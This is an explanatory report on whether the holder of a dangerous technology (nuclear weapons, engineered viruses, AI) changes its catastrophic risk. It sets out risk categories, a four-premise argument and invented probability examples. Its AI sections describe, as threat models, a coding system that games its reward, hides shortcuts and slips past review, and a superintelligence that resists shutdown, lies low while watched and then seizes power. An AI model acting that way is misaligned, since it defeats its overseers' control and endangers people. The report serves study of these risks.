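# Whether the Controller of a Technology Can Change Its Catastrophic Risk

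## What a controller is and how technologies cause catastrophes

Some people who worry about a dangerous technology, such as nuclear weapons, engineered viruses or advanced artificial intelligence (AI), first ask which government or company controls it, what that controller's aims are, and how carefully it is run. Others answer that the controller does not matter, because a technology that can kill on a vast scale is dangerous whoever controls it.

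In the debate over AI, people also disagree about where the danger comes from. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps speakers' arguments about AI risk, records eight speakers who see AI as a tool that people direct and so attribute any danger to civilisation to human misuse. People with this view have an obvious reason to ask who is directing the tool. Others locate the danger in AI systems that act on their own, and for them it is less clear what a change of owner would do. The two camps also use words like "control", "risk" and "accident" in different senses, so these terms need to be defined before the arguments are discussed.

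### The controller

The controller of a technology is the person, company or state that decides whether and how to build and operate it. A president with authority to launch missiles is a controller, and so is the company that trains an AI model. A technology can have several controllers. For example, the company decides what its AI model may do, while the state decides whether the company may sell the model.

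A party can have the power to decide about a technology without being in control of it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and to achieve them reliably. On this account, individuals, groups and institutions can all have control, in varying degrees. Control is also relative, since one party may be in control of a situation in which another has lost it. If a government orders a reactor and the reactor melts down, the government was its controller throughout, in the sense used here, but was not in control at the end.

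Four things about a controller could affect how dangerous a technology is in its hands. Its intentions are what it wants the technology to do, and to whom. Its competence is how well its people understand the technology and how quickly they notice problems. Its resources for safety are the money, staff, equipment and time it can devote to testing, guarding and repair. Its freedom from competitive pressure is its ability to slow down without a rival overtaking it. A controller can be strong in some of these and weak in others. For example, a bus company may care about its passengers and train its drivers thoroughly but have no money for new brakes. Or it may have the money but cut maintenance because a rival has lowered its fares.

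A technology's controller can also change while the technology stays the same. An election can give a new president control of a nuclear arsenal, an heir can succeed a ruler, and a founder can sell a company. A thief who copies an AI model leaves the original in place, so the model then has two controllers, who may want opposite things. If a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, making it an open-weight model, anyone with the right hardware can run and alter it. Anyone who judges how safe a technology is with its present controller therefore has to specify how long that judgement holds.

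### Hazard, risk and catastrophe

A hazard is something that could do harm. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. A can of petrol is the same hazard in a locked shed as beside a bonfire, but the risk is higher beside the bonfire.

With AI, the hazard is usually a capability. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) classifies AI models' capabilities as hazards because they are dual-use. For example, a model that knows a lot of biology can help medical researchers or help someone make a weapon. The paper then traces a path from the hazard (a model with that capability) through an event (somebody releases a pathogen) to a consequence (mass injury and death). A controller might intervene at any point on this path by withholding the capability,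 keeping the wrong people away from the model, or limiting the damage after a pathogen is released.

A little notation makes the disagreement more exact. Let c stand for a controller and r for a route by which a technology could cause catastrophe, and count each possible event under one route only. The expected harm is then

R(c) = Σ P(r | c) × H(r | c),

where P(r | c) is the probability of a catastrophe by that route over some fixed period, H(r | c) is the harm to expect if it happens, and the sum runs over all the routes. The dispute is about how much R changes when c changes and the technology does not. For AI nobody has reliable numbers to put into such a formula, and Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that a single equation multiplying capability, autonomy and access together would hide important differences between the mechanisms. It does help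 to keep probability and severity apart, because a controller could improve one and leave the other alone.

Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills or ruins people on a vast scale. Writers set different thresholds for this scale. Chin's examples are several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order.

Species-level risk, which much of the literature calls existential risk, is narrower. It is the chance that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses power over its future. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three endpoints. In extinction, no human remains alive. In irreversible collapse, some people survive but permanently lose the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, people may survive and even prosper, but they have no meaningful influence over where civilisation goes and no realistic way of regaining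 it. This report counts both collapse and disempowerment as a permanent loss of power over the future.

A catastrophe can fall far short of a species-level outcome, because people live all over the world in very different circumstances and some could adapt after even an unprecedented disaster. A war that killed hundreds of millions would be a catastrophe, but it would not reach any of the three endpoints if the survivors kept the means to recover. Anyone who argues that a technology threatens the species therefore has to show that it could do terrible damage and also explain why recovery would fail.

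### Misuse, accident and structure

The most widely used classification of the routes to catastrophe comes from an essay on AI policy, *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). Analysts had been dividing AI's risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories look only at the last step before the harm, when someone misuses the system or the system misbehaves. They added a structural perspective, which looks at the incentives and circumstances that led to that step.

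They distinguish the three by asking what change would have averted the harm. Changing a malicious person's motives, incentives or access would have averted misuse, and a more patient, competent or cautious engineer would have averted an accident. With structural risk, changing any one agent would leave the danger about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. The scheme suits a question about controllers well because it already sorts harms by whether a different person in the same position would have made a difference.

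Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), of the AI company Google DeepMind, give a later version in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They name four areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. They sort mainly by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse the adversary is the user, and in misalignment it is the AI system. Mistakes happen because the world is complicated, and structural risks grow out of incentives and culture. In effect, this splits the older "accident" category in two, separating a system that does harm unwittingly from one that in some sense registers that its developers would object. The researchers note that the areas overlap. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help smuggle out its own parameters.

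Misuse here means harm that the controller or another user intends, as when a driver steers a car into a crowd. If the wrongdoer is the controller, the controller's intentions matter most. If the wrongdoer is an outsider, the controller's competence and resources also matter, because somebody has to secure the technology, vet its users and watch for abuse. Competitive pressure can matter too, since Shah and colleagues note that such safeguards are often costly and can slow development. They define misuse more narrowly, as harm by users who act against the developer's intent. Their definition excludes developers and governments that set out to do harm, which are the cases people have in mind when they worry about who controls a technology.

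An accident is unintended harm caused by error or malfunction. For example, an AI system running a power grid might overload a transmission line and cause a blackout because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. A controller's competence and resources for safety are the features most likely to matter here. Shah and colleagues list ordinary engineering remedies, such as releasing a system in stages and keeping it out of situations with extreme stakes. All of these take skill, money or time, and pressure from rivals can reduce the time available.

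People can be to blame for an accident. Rohin Shah, the first author of the DeepMind paper, made this point in a comment on the LessWrong forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, noting that the Boeing 737 MAX incidents were accidents and that people blame Boeing for them. Another commenter placed negligence somewhere between accident and misuse. That seems right for a controller who knows of a danger and does nothing, so intentions can matter for accidents too, through how much the controller cares about harm to other people.

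Structural risk is harm that arises from competition, or from how actors are arranged, without any one actor's malice or error. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate it with the railways of 1914. The trains ran as designed, but on one prominent interpretation, Europe's interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilising their armies, which helped bring on a war that many of them entered defensively. Historians still argue over how much the timetables contributed, so the example is more useful as an illustration than as evidence.

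Their more ordinary example is a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking system to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that system off because they feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. The crash looks like an accident if one considers only the car, but these career and market pressures appear to have led to it. Better engineers might have helped, and so might less competitive pressure on the company.

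Of a controller's features, freedom from competitive pressure affects this route most directly. The expert survey *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the same mechanism in AI development, where developers or states race to build and deploy systems for strategic or economic advantage, which raises the risk that they release unsafe ones. A controller with a long lead can choose not to hurry, but one without a lead may not have time to put its good intentions, able staff and ample money to use.

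### Superintelligence, misalignment and loss of control

Superintelligence is AI that substantially surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including research, planning, programming and persuasion. It is still hypothetical. Shah and colleagues see no fundamental barrier that would stop current methods from producing AI beyond the human level, and they treat greater capabilities as a serious possibility to prepare for. Even systems no smarter than people could achieve things people can't if a developer ran very many of them at high speed. Supervision is difficult in practice, and it gets harder as the gap in ability between the system and its overseer widens.

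Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. It can happen because developers shape a modern system's behaviour by training it on examples and rewards, rather than writing its goals into it line by line. Sometimes the reward is faulty, so the system scores well by doing something nobody wanted (specification gaming). Sometimes the system learns a goal that fits everything in training but differs from the intended goal in new situations (goal misgeneralisation). Shah and colleagues sketch a case that combines the two. Developers reward a coding system whenever a change it proposes goes into use, and it learns to get changes accepted, which is not quite the same as writing good code. It takes shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to look. Later, with more permissions and less oversight, it inserts a flaw that lets it deploy code without review.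 The system could do all this without malice or consciousness. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that extra resources and continued operation can be useful to a system whatever its final goal, although not every capable system will necessarily seek them.

Loss of control is a route to catastrophe peculiar to AI, in which a system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. A small-scale parallel is a computer virus that its author cannot stop once it has spread to other people's machines. Bengio and colleagues give three conditions for severe loss of control: the system has capabilities that could undermine human control, it has a propensity to use them that way, and people deploy it where it has the access and opportunity to do so. The more common worry is that this propensity would come from misalignment, but a person could also deliberately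 build or instruct a system to escape control. Experts disagree sharply about how likely loss of control is. Some think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible, while others expect that AI will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

All four features of a controller could affect this route, but only before control is lost, because afterwards the system has no controller. Intentions matter if somebody wants an uncontrolled system. Competence affects whether a developer can detect and correct a misaligned goal, and resources affect how long it can test the system and how closely it can monitor it. Competitive pressure affects how soon the system goes into use and how much access it gets. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) applies this last point to war. It hypothesizes that conflict makes people more likely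 to deploy misaligned systems, and to do so in conditions where it is hard or costly to detect the problem and limit the damage. The paper rates the evidence for these mechanisms as weaker than the evidence on how non-great-power conflicts lead to great-power escalation or catastrophic terrorism.

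## The argument that no controller makes the technology safe

Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General of the United Nations, argued that keeping nuclear weapons out of the wrong hands was not enough, because "there are no right hands for wrong weapons". He was objecting to the way governments often describe the danger of these weapons. He made the argument in a speech on disarmament, the *Secretary-General’s Address at the Monterey Institute of International Studies* (2013), and repeated the line three months later in *There Are no Right Hands that Can Handle These Wrong Weapons* (2013), a speech about stopping terrorists and other non-state groups from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. His deputy, Jan Eliasson, later repeated it to the Security Council, as Sambira reported in *No “right hands for wrong weapons,” says deputy UN chief*.

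The speeches in which Ban used this slogan contain most of an argument for it. He quoted President Kennedy's warning that everyone lives under a nuclear sword of Damocles, hanging by a thread that accident, miscalculation or madness could cut. Accident and miscalculation can happen under a leader who has no wish to use the weapons. Ban told his audience to stop looking for clever ways to strengthen the thread and to work out how to remove the sword. He also rejected the main reason for keeping nuclear weapons, calling deterrence an obstacle to peace, and he thought education could help refute the idea that disarmament is utopian. Whether he was right about deterrence is a historical question, but we can examine the form of his argument without answering it.

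### The four premises

The same reasoning could apply to an engineered virus or an AI system. In general form it runs:

1. The technology has a route to catastrophe that does not pass through its controller's intentions.
2. No available controller can close that route far enough.
3. The loss would be so large, or so hard to reverse, that the remaining risk is unacceptable.
4. Forgoing the technology is possible, and would not be worse.

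Conclusion: people must restrain the technology itself, and not only its holder.

Accidents satisfy premise 1, and so does theft, because the thief's intentions are not the controller's. Structural harm also satisfies it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention AI's possible effect on nuclear deterrence as a danger that is neither misuse nor accident. For example, a country that fears a rival's AI could find its hidden missiles might ready them to launch more quickly, although nobody wants a war and no system has failed. Some technologies, such as the guillotine, do not satisfy premise 1. A guillotine kills almost nobody its operator did not mean to kill, so a ruler who never orders an execution makes it safe.

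Premise 2 depends heavily on which controllers count as "available". A controller with perfect judgement and unlimited time does not count if none exists. But the candidates should include institutions as well as leaders and companies. Two governments might each hold one of two keys, or a firm might have to stop work whenever an outside inspector objects. Showing that each of three rival states would run too high a risk does not show that a body run jointly by all three would do so.

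Premise 3 is partly a value judgement. Two people who agree that a technology has a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe can still disagree about whether to accept that risk, because they differ on how much good the technology does or whether the people at risk have consented. Reversibility matters because people make most technologies safer by learning from disasters. Engineers improve planes after investigators study a crash, but nobody could learn from an event that killed everyone.

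Premise 4 contains two separate claims, that people can do without the technology and that they would be no worse off without it. Suppose a dam above a town might burst, and no engineer can make it safe enough. Draining the reservoir could still be a mistake if the town has no other source of water.

The conclusion also doesn't specify what kind of restraint to adopt. People could ban a technology, or they could limit how many copies exist, how powerful they are, or what anyone may use them for. If the problem with premise 2 arises only above a certain arsenal size, the argument supports a cap at that size, not a stricter limit.

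### The strong, floor and weak claims

People who say that a technology is a risk in anybody's hands may mean quite different things. This is partly because, as Hansson (2004) observes in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, "risk" in ordinary speech often refers vaguely to any situation where something bad is possible but not certain. The meanings are easier to separate if we set aside the expected harm R(c) defined earlier, hold the size of the catastrophe fixed and compare probabilities.

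Let P(catastrophe | technology operated, controller c) be the probability of a catastrophe over some fixed period, given that controller c operates the technology. Let t be the highest probability that would be acceptable. Three claims are then possible:

- **Strong claim:** P(catastrophe | technology operated, controller c) is the same for every c.
- **Floor claim:** the probability varies with c, but even its lowest value among the available controllers is above t.
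- **Weak claim:** the probability is above zero for every c.

The weak claim, that a technology could cause a catastrophe whoever controls it, is true of most technologies. A box of matches could start a fire that destroys a city, and a fishing boat could bring home a new disease. If that possibility were enough to justify restraint, people would have to restrain nearly every technology.

The strong claim is rarely true, because it requires that a controller's intentions, competence, resources and freedom from competitive pressure make no difference overall to the chance of catastrophe. Even if it were true, it would not be enough to justify a ban. The claim would hold for a technology with a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe no matter who controlled it, and a risk that small would give nobody a reason to ban the technology.

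The argument therefore depends on the floor claim, which combines premises 2 and 3. Supporting this claim requires estimating the risk under the best available controller and defending the threshold t. A critic can rebut it by identifying a controller whose risk is below t or by giving a reason to accept a higher t. Many arguments about who should hold a technology neither support nor rebut the claim. Even if one country would run the technology more safely than another, the risk under the safer country may still be far above t.

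The probability has to be conditional on operating the technology, because otherwise the floor claim is easy to refute. If a pacifist took control of a nuclear arsenal and had every warhead dismantled, the risk from that arsenal would fall almost to zero. This doesn't refute the argument, because the pacifist would have removed the risk by giving up the technology, as the conclusion recommends. The question is whether anyone could have the technology's benefits at an acceptable risk.

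In this argument, operating a technology has to include keeping it in a condition to do harm, as well as actively using it. The political theorist Langdon Winner remarks in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that a ship at sea may need one captain and an obedient crew, while a ship out of service at the dock needs only a caretaker. A missile in its silo differs from the docked ship because its owner is using it to deter an attack, and somebody could launch it by mistake. Similarly, a virus in a freezer can escape, and a thief can copy an AI model that its developer never released.

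Controllers also differ in how much they use a technology. A laboratory that does a tenth as many dangerous experiments as its neighbour may have a tenth of the accidents without being any more careful, so comparing their skill requires holding the number of experiments fixed. A laboratory that is safer because it does less is already practising some of the restraint that the argument recommends.

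### An invented example

Suppose, using invented figures, that either a reckless or a careful holder could operate the same technology. With the reckless holder, the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 2% from misuse, 1% from accident and 0.5% from structural causes. With the careful holder, it is 0.1% from misuse, 0.3% from accident and 0.5% from structural causes. The structural risk is the same for both because it comes from rivalry with other holders, which continues whichever of the two is in charge.

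If the three routes are independent, the chance of getting through a year safely is the product of the chances of avoiding each one. The yearly risks are then

reckless: 1 − (0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995) ≈ 3.5%

careful: 1 − (0.999 × 0.997 × 0.995) ≈ 0.9%.

If the yearly risk p stays constant, the chance of at least one catastrophe in fifty years is 1 − (1 − p)^50, which is about 83% for the reckless holder and 36% for the careful one. The table shows some variations.

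| Case (invented figures) | Risk per year | Risk over fifty years |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless holder | 3.5% | 83% |
| Careful holder | 0.9% | 36% |
| Reckless holder, structural risk cut to 0.1% | 3.1% | 79% |
| Careful holder, structural risk cut to 0.1% | 0.5% | 22% |
| One holder for 25 years, then the other | 0.9% and 3.5% | 67% |

The strong claim is false here, because the careful holder's yearly risk is about a quarter of the reckless holder's. The floor claim is true for anyone who thinks the careful holder's 36% chance of catastrophe over fifty years is too high. Careful management mostly delays catastrophe: the reckless holder reaches an even chance of it after about 20 years, and the careful holder after about 77. Those extra decades could be very valuable if people used them to dismantle the technology or make it safer, and less so if everyone carried on as before.

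If people will accept at most a 1% chance of catastrophe over fifty years, a holder would have to keep the yearly risk to about 0.02%. The structural part of the risk alone is 25 times that, so even a holder who eliminated every accident and every misuse would exceed the limit. Only a change in relations between the rivals, such as a treaty, could bring the risk low enough.

If a treaty cut the structural risk to 0.1% a year, the careful holder's fifty-year risk would fall from 36% to 22%. The reckless holder's would fall only from 83% to 79%, because most of that risk comes from misuse and accident. So the more careful the holder, the larger the share of the remaining risk that the holder can't control.

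Replacing the careful holder with the reckless one after 25 years raises the fifty-year risk from 36% to 67%. The risk is the same if the reckless holder goes first, although a catastrophe is then likely to come sooner. Anyone who recommends a technology because its present holder is careful is therefore also relying on later holders to be careful.

These results assume that the routes are independent within a single year, but this matters little, since the yearly figures would be 2% and 0.5% even if the routes overlapped as much as possible. They also assume a constant, known yearly risk, which matters more. Suppose people think the careful holder's yearly risk is equally likely to be zero or about 1.8%. The first-year risk still averages 0.9%, but the fifty-year risk is about 30% instead of 36%, because each safe year is some evidence that the risk was zero all along. The example also assumes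 that no holder can affect the structural risk, which is too pessimistic if a careful government would negotiate with its rivals and a reckless one would not.

### Errors in using the argument

One common error is to treat a possible catastrophe as a probable one. *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2004), an article on debates over nanotechnology, uses the term "mere possibility argument" for drawing a conclusion only from the possibility that a choice will have some consequence. Opponents of nanotechnology wanted to stop it because it could lead to disaster, and its keenest supporters wanted to speed it up because it could solve many of humanity's problems. If possibility alone were a sufficient reason, it would justify both stopping the technology and speeding it up.

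The same thing can happen with premise 2. Someone describes how even a careful controller could lose a virus or launch a missile by mistake, and everybody agrees that it could happen. That establishes the weak claim. The floor claim requires evidence about how often the steps leading to such an accident occur, such as records of near misses, equipment tests, or a good reason to think that the safeguards would all fail together. The opposite error is to treat a risk as zero because nobody can put a number on it. When the loss is enormous, t may be very low, and a small but well-supported probability could exceed it.

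People also mistake "no controller is safe" for "all controllers are equally dangerous". Ban's slogan makes this mistake easy, although he did not treat all states alike. In the January speech he called on every nuclear-armed state to reconsider its policy and expressed particular concern about Iran and North Korea. Arms Control Law's *What the UN Secretary-General said at the Monterey Institute of International Studies* (2013) criticised him for passing over India, Pakistan and Israel after declaring emphatically that no hands were right. It conceded that those three had not violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, since they had never joined it.

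The criticism is fair if Ban meant the strong claim, under which no holder deserves more worry than another. If he meant the floor claim, he could consistently worry more about some holders while thinking that all should disarm. He would still need a reason for his choice of countries, and whether a state has broken a treaty is at best a rough guide to how likely its weapons are to cause a catastrophe.

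Another error is to move from a high floor to prohibition without premise 4. An attempted ban still carries risk because it might fail. In the invented example, suppose that a ban either works completely or fails completely, and that failure leaves the reckless holder running the technology for all fifty years. Leaving the technology with the careful holder carries a 36% risk. The ban carries an 83% risk multiplied by its chance of failure, so it is safer only if its chance of success is above about 56%. If a failed ban would instead leave the careful holder in charge, any chance of success would reduce the risk.

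Two people could therefore accept the same floor but disagree about the ban because they expect different people to end up with the technology. The common reply that someone worse will build the technology is an objection to premise 4. It gives no reason to think the person replying could operate the technology safely.

### Whether technology is neutral

Ban called the weapons wrong as well as dangerous, and in the same speech he said he hoped for a culture that would reject all weapons of mass destruction as immoral. Philosophers disagree about whether an object can be good or bad apart from what people do with it. A familiar view is that it can't, and that a knife is neutral whether someone uses it to kill a person or peel an orange.

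Joseph Pitt defends this view in a 2014 paper whose title borrows the slogan that guns don't kill, people do. As Miller reconstructs his argument in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, if objects contained values in any interesting sense, we could identify those values by examining the objects, and we can't. Pitt imagines looking at the plans of a road bridge and finding heights and depths but no values. An engineer who chooses a cheaper way to cast a concrete ceiling weighs cost against safety, but Pitt thinks this shows only that the engineer's decision involves values, as every human decision does. He also worries that people who deny that technology is neutral will blame machines for their own acts.

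Pitt could accept all four premises. They concern what a technology is likely to cause, and an object can be dangerous without having any values. A boulder balanced above a village has no values, but the villagers still have good reason to move it. Pitt might object to the phrase "restrain the technology itself", since only people can obey a rule. A rule against building a certain weapon is indeed a rule for people, but it counts as a restraint on the technology because it applies to everyone, however good their intentions. The argument also doesn't excuse controllers, since a government that keeps a weapon it cannot operate safely is responsible for keeping it.

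Winner disagrees with Pitt about neutrality. His best-known example is a set of low bridges on Long Island, some with only nine feet of clearance. He says the planner Robert Moses designed them to keep buses, and so poor and Black passengers, off the roads to the beach. Miller notes that historians have disputed the story. Winner's more relevant claim here is that some technologies require, or at least strongly favour, a particular arrangement of power. The atom bomb is his clearest case of a requirement. He argues that as long as it exists, a rigid, centralised chain of command has to control it, whatever the regime or the character of its rulers.

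That claim has the same form as the strong claim, but it is about political power, not the probability of catastrophe. It counts against a strong claim about catastrophe, because a rigid chain of command is meant to keep the bomb's handling predictable, which would be pointless if management made no difference to the danger. Winner also allows that people may manage some of the risks that nuclear power poses to health and safety, but he objects to what this would involve. If plutonium became a common fuel, he expects that the fear of theft would lead to background checks, wiretapping and informers, among ordinary citizens as well as nuclear workers. A controller could reduce the misuse figure in this way and leave people much less free.

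So Winner would probably grant that some controllers are safer than others, but add that the safest may be one nobody should want. He would support asking first whether to adopt a technology at all, at least for technologies like the bomb. He thinks societies have by far the most choice when they first introduce a technology, because investment, equipment and habit later make it hard to change. If so, premise 4 is easier to satisfy early on, when there is usually less evidence for premise 2. But he says many technologies are flexible, and their effects depend on who chooses the design.

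Miller says more than Winner about how to find values in an object. He holds that an artefact embodies a value if its function is value-laden, it needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and those features have no other reasonable justification. He follows the philosopher Eric Katz in applying this kind of test to the Nazi death camps, whose furnaces had extra chambers to burn bodies faster and did not keep the ashes of different people apart. He adds that values built into objects can outlast the people who put them there, because old systems are hard to replace. He notes that, as of 2016, computers from the 1970s that used eight-inch floppy disks still controlled the American nuclear arsenal.

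Miller thinks that expecting people to misuse a neutral object is a weaker reason not to build it than the object's embodying evil. A neutral object's bad uses have to be weighed against its good ones, but he thinks an object that embodies evil should not be built even in an emergency. His fanciful example is gas chambers that would protect the living from flesh-eating zombies. The four-premise argument involves weighing, so it gives the kind of reason Miller considers weaker. He could still accept it as sufficient when the expected harm is large enough.

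Miller's own approach would allow a prohibition without premise 4, since it would not matter whether forgoing the technology was worse. It fits a warhead designed to destroy a city, because some of the warhead's features are hard to justify by any other purpose. It fits an AI model that knows a lot of biology less well, because the same knowledge is useful in medicine. Miller offers his principle as a sufficient condition, not a necessary one, so the poor fit does not prove that the model is neutral, but the case for restraining it would have to rest mainly on what it is likely to cause.

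An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) describes a more direct way that technology could fail to be neutral. For most of human history, a technology could do nothing unless people made and used it, so there was always a person to praise or blame. That would change if a technology developed its own preferences and acted on them. A controller's good intentions would then offer less protection, because the technology might act on preferences the controller doesn't share.

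## The view that nobody could hold superintelligence safely

A technology with preferences of its own would satisfy the argument's first premise more fully than a bomb does. Some people think superintelligence would be such a technology, and that no existing government, company or alliance could control it. Others think nobody could hold it safely even if it obeyed every order, because they expect its powers to spread to people who would misuse them, or competition to push humans out of important decisions. These reasons are separate, so refuting one does not refute the others.

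### The system would not obey its holder

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation, has spent two decades studying how to give an AI system the right goals. MIRI's *The Problem* sets out why its researchers expect superintelligence to kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI's thinking, make the same case for a general audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The argument has four steps.

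This view begins with the claim that AI will surpass human ability. Once people have automated a mental task, computers have usually come to do it far better than anyone. Within a year, AI went from never having won a match of the board game Go against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and adding computing power to a system is much easier than enlarging a brain. A system that was good at AI research could also help build its successor.

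The next step in the argument is that a superintelligence would pursue goals. MIRI means only that the system would keep steering events towards a particular outcome when something gets in the way, which doesn't require feelings. The chess program Stockfish does this when it finds a new plan after an opponent blocks its first one. Companies want systems that can finish long projects, and because such projects go wrong in ways nobody foresees, those systems have to be good at getting round obstacles. People can be obstacles too, since a system is more likely to achieve its goal, whatever that is, if nobody switches it off or changes the goal.

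The next claim is that the goals would be wrong because of goal misgeneralisation in training. MIRI compares training with evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste served reproduction reasonably well until people invented junk food. MIRI separates the problem of choosing a good goal (outer alignment) from the problem of getting any chosen goal into the system (inner alignment), and considers inner alignment more basic. It thinks developers are so far from solving inner alignment that they could not yet give a system even a badly specified goal.

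Testing would not reveal the mistake, because a system that cannot take over is in a different situation from one that can. If a system behaves well while it is being watched and has little power, that is weak evidence of how it would behave with great power. The only conclusive test would give the system a real chance to seize power, and if it did so, the result would be irreversible, as premise 3 describes.

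The last step in the argument is that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. It would not need to hate people to kill them, because they use land, energy and materials that would help with almost any other project, and they could build a second superintelligence to compete with it. Waste heat from very rapid industrial growth might also make the Earth uninhabitable. As a lower bound on such a system's abilities, MIRI imagines a nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, and so do about two centuries of work each week. Physical experiments would slow them down, but MIRI expects them to work like the designers of space probes, who plan for a long time and test sparingly. MIRI rejects the suggestion that such a system would profit from trading with people, arguing that people did not keep trading with horses once they had cars.

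"If anyone builds ASI [artificial superintelligence], everyone dies," MIRI concludes, and it says this holds for companies, armies, democracies and dictatorships. That sounds like the strong claim, though MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon. If even the safest available developer ran a 90% risk, the most reckless developer's risk could be only about a ninth higher, so at this level the strong claim and the floor claim are nearly the same.

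MIRI limits this claim to superintelligence built with anything like the field's present methods and understanding, as Yudkowsky and Soares do in their book. MIRI expects that safe ways of building it exist in principle, and that finding them could take several generations of researchers. So its argument supports premise 2 for the controllers available today, but a later one might succeed. Critics of premise 2 might propose a well-funded crash programme to solve alignment as a candidate. MIRI doubts this would work, because whoever chose the programme's experts would already need to be able to tell a correct solution from a fatal one.

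For all four steps to hold with 90% probability, each must be about 97% likely on average, given the ones before it. This doesn't account for the chance that nobody manages to build such a system. If each step is 80% likely, the total probability falls to 41%. Someone could therefore think MIRI is badly overconfident and still believe that the risk is far higher than anyone would accept from a bridge or an airliner.

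In *Control Inversion* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that to have meaningful control of a system, its holder must be able to understand what it is doing, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that these abilities are essentially out of reach with superintelligence. If the system's goals conflict with the holder's, the holder is competing with something faster and better at strategy.

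More unusually, Aguirre argues that control would fail even if alignment were perfect. He imagines a chief executive who experiences time at a fiftieth of her company's speed, so that a year of its business passes in about a week of her life. Even if her staff are entirely loyal, they have to make nearly all the decisions without her, and the company has changed by the time she has read a report on it. She can still overrule people, but usually too late to prevent the consequences. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, raises the related difficulty that people would struggle to give a superintelligence sensible instructions, whether or not it would follow them. Ants with a human servant could presumably ask for sugar, but they could not say what they thought of most things the servant could do.

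Someone who rejects MIRI's third step therefore still has to answer Aguirre. His second argument less clearly leads to catastrophe, since a loyal company might do very well under a slow executive. But it does show that the holder would rely on the system's goals and could do little to correct them, which makes a small error in those goals more serious.

Ordinary tools give power to the people who hold them. Aguirre expects AI to do this less as it becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous, and increasingly to absorb power instead. If so, winning a race to superintelligence would only determine who released an uncontrollable power into the world. This supports premise 4, because a state that gave up the technology would be giving up something it could not have kept. It also changes the common worry that someone worse will build superintelligence. That builder would gain nothing lasting,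 but everyone else would still have to stop them.

Like MIRI, Aguirre allows for an exception. He thinks developers might in theory reach controllable superintelligence by building systems whose behaviour they can formally verify and extending their capabilities gradually and with extreme care, but that this would mean reversing almost all of their present priorities. His earlier essay, *Keep the Future Human* (2023), attributes the danger to the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, all at or above the level of the most capable people. If he is right, people could give up systems that combine all three and keep those that lack one, such as a very capable program that only predicts how proteins fold. Premise 4 would then be much easier to satisfy than if they had to do without AI altogether.

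The best objection is that alignment may be tractable, perhaps because AI will help to solve it. Before anyone builds a superintelligence, developers may have systems about as capable as good human researchers and could have them work on alignment under close supervision. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of MIRI's essay *The problem* thinks that three years of work with near-human systems would make an AI takeover look about three times less likely. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* gives a reason why this period might be fairly safe. An AI system that chose its plans rationally would attempt a takeover only if it saw a realistic chance of success, and a near-human system in a well-guarded laboratory may not have one.

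MIRI replies that using unaligned systems to align their successors is unsound. Alignment research is complex, and supervisors who can't check the results have to trust the system that produced them. Good behaviour in the meantime would prove little, because lying low until an opportunity comes is an obvious strategy that even quite unintelligent people manage. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) notes a similar circularity in plans for a superintelligence that accepts correction. The system would have to accept limits that it could overcome, and if it does so because it truly values accepting them, somebody has already solved the alignment problem. The paper allows that a capable system might reason its way to accepting correction, because keeping people's trust would help it to govern well among many other agents, but nobody could count on that in advance.

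Much of this disagreement is about whether lessons from weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones. If capabilities grow in small steps, developers get many attempts, each a little harder than the last. If capabilities jump, or if the important problems appear only once a system could win a fight, developers may get only one attempt. The behaviour of current models is some evidence on this, but those models are not in the situation MIRI fears. Even if the commenter is right, applying the threefold reduction to MIRI's own figure would still leave a risk of around 30%, which is far too high to refute the floor claim.

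### The technology would not stay with its holder

Michael Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger of superintelligence would remain even if developers solved alignment and every system did what its operator asked, because the danger lies in the power these systems confer. If they give people far more destructive power than humanity has now, he thinks civilisation is in serious trouble whether or not the machines stay under control. A rogue system is one case of this wider problem.

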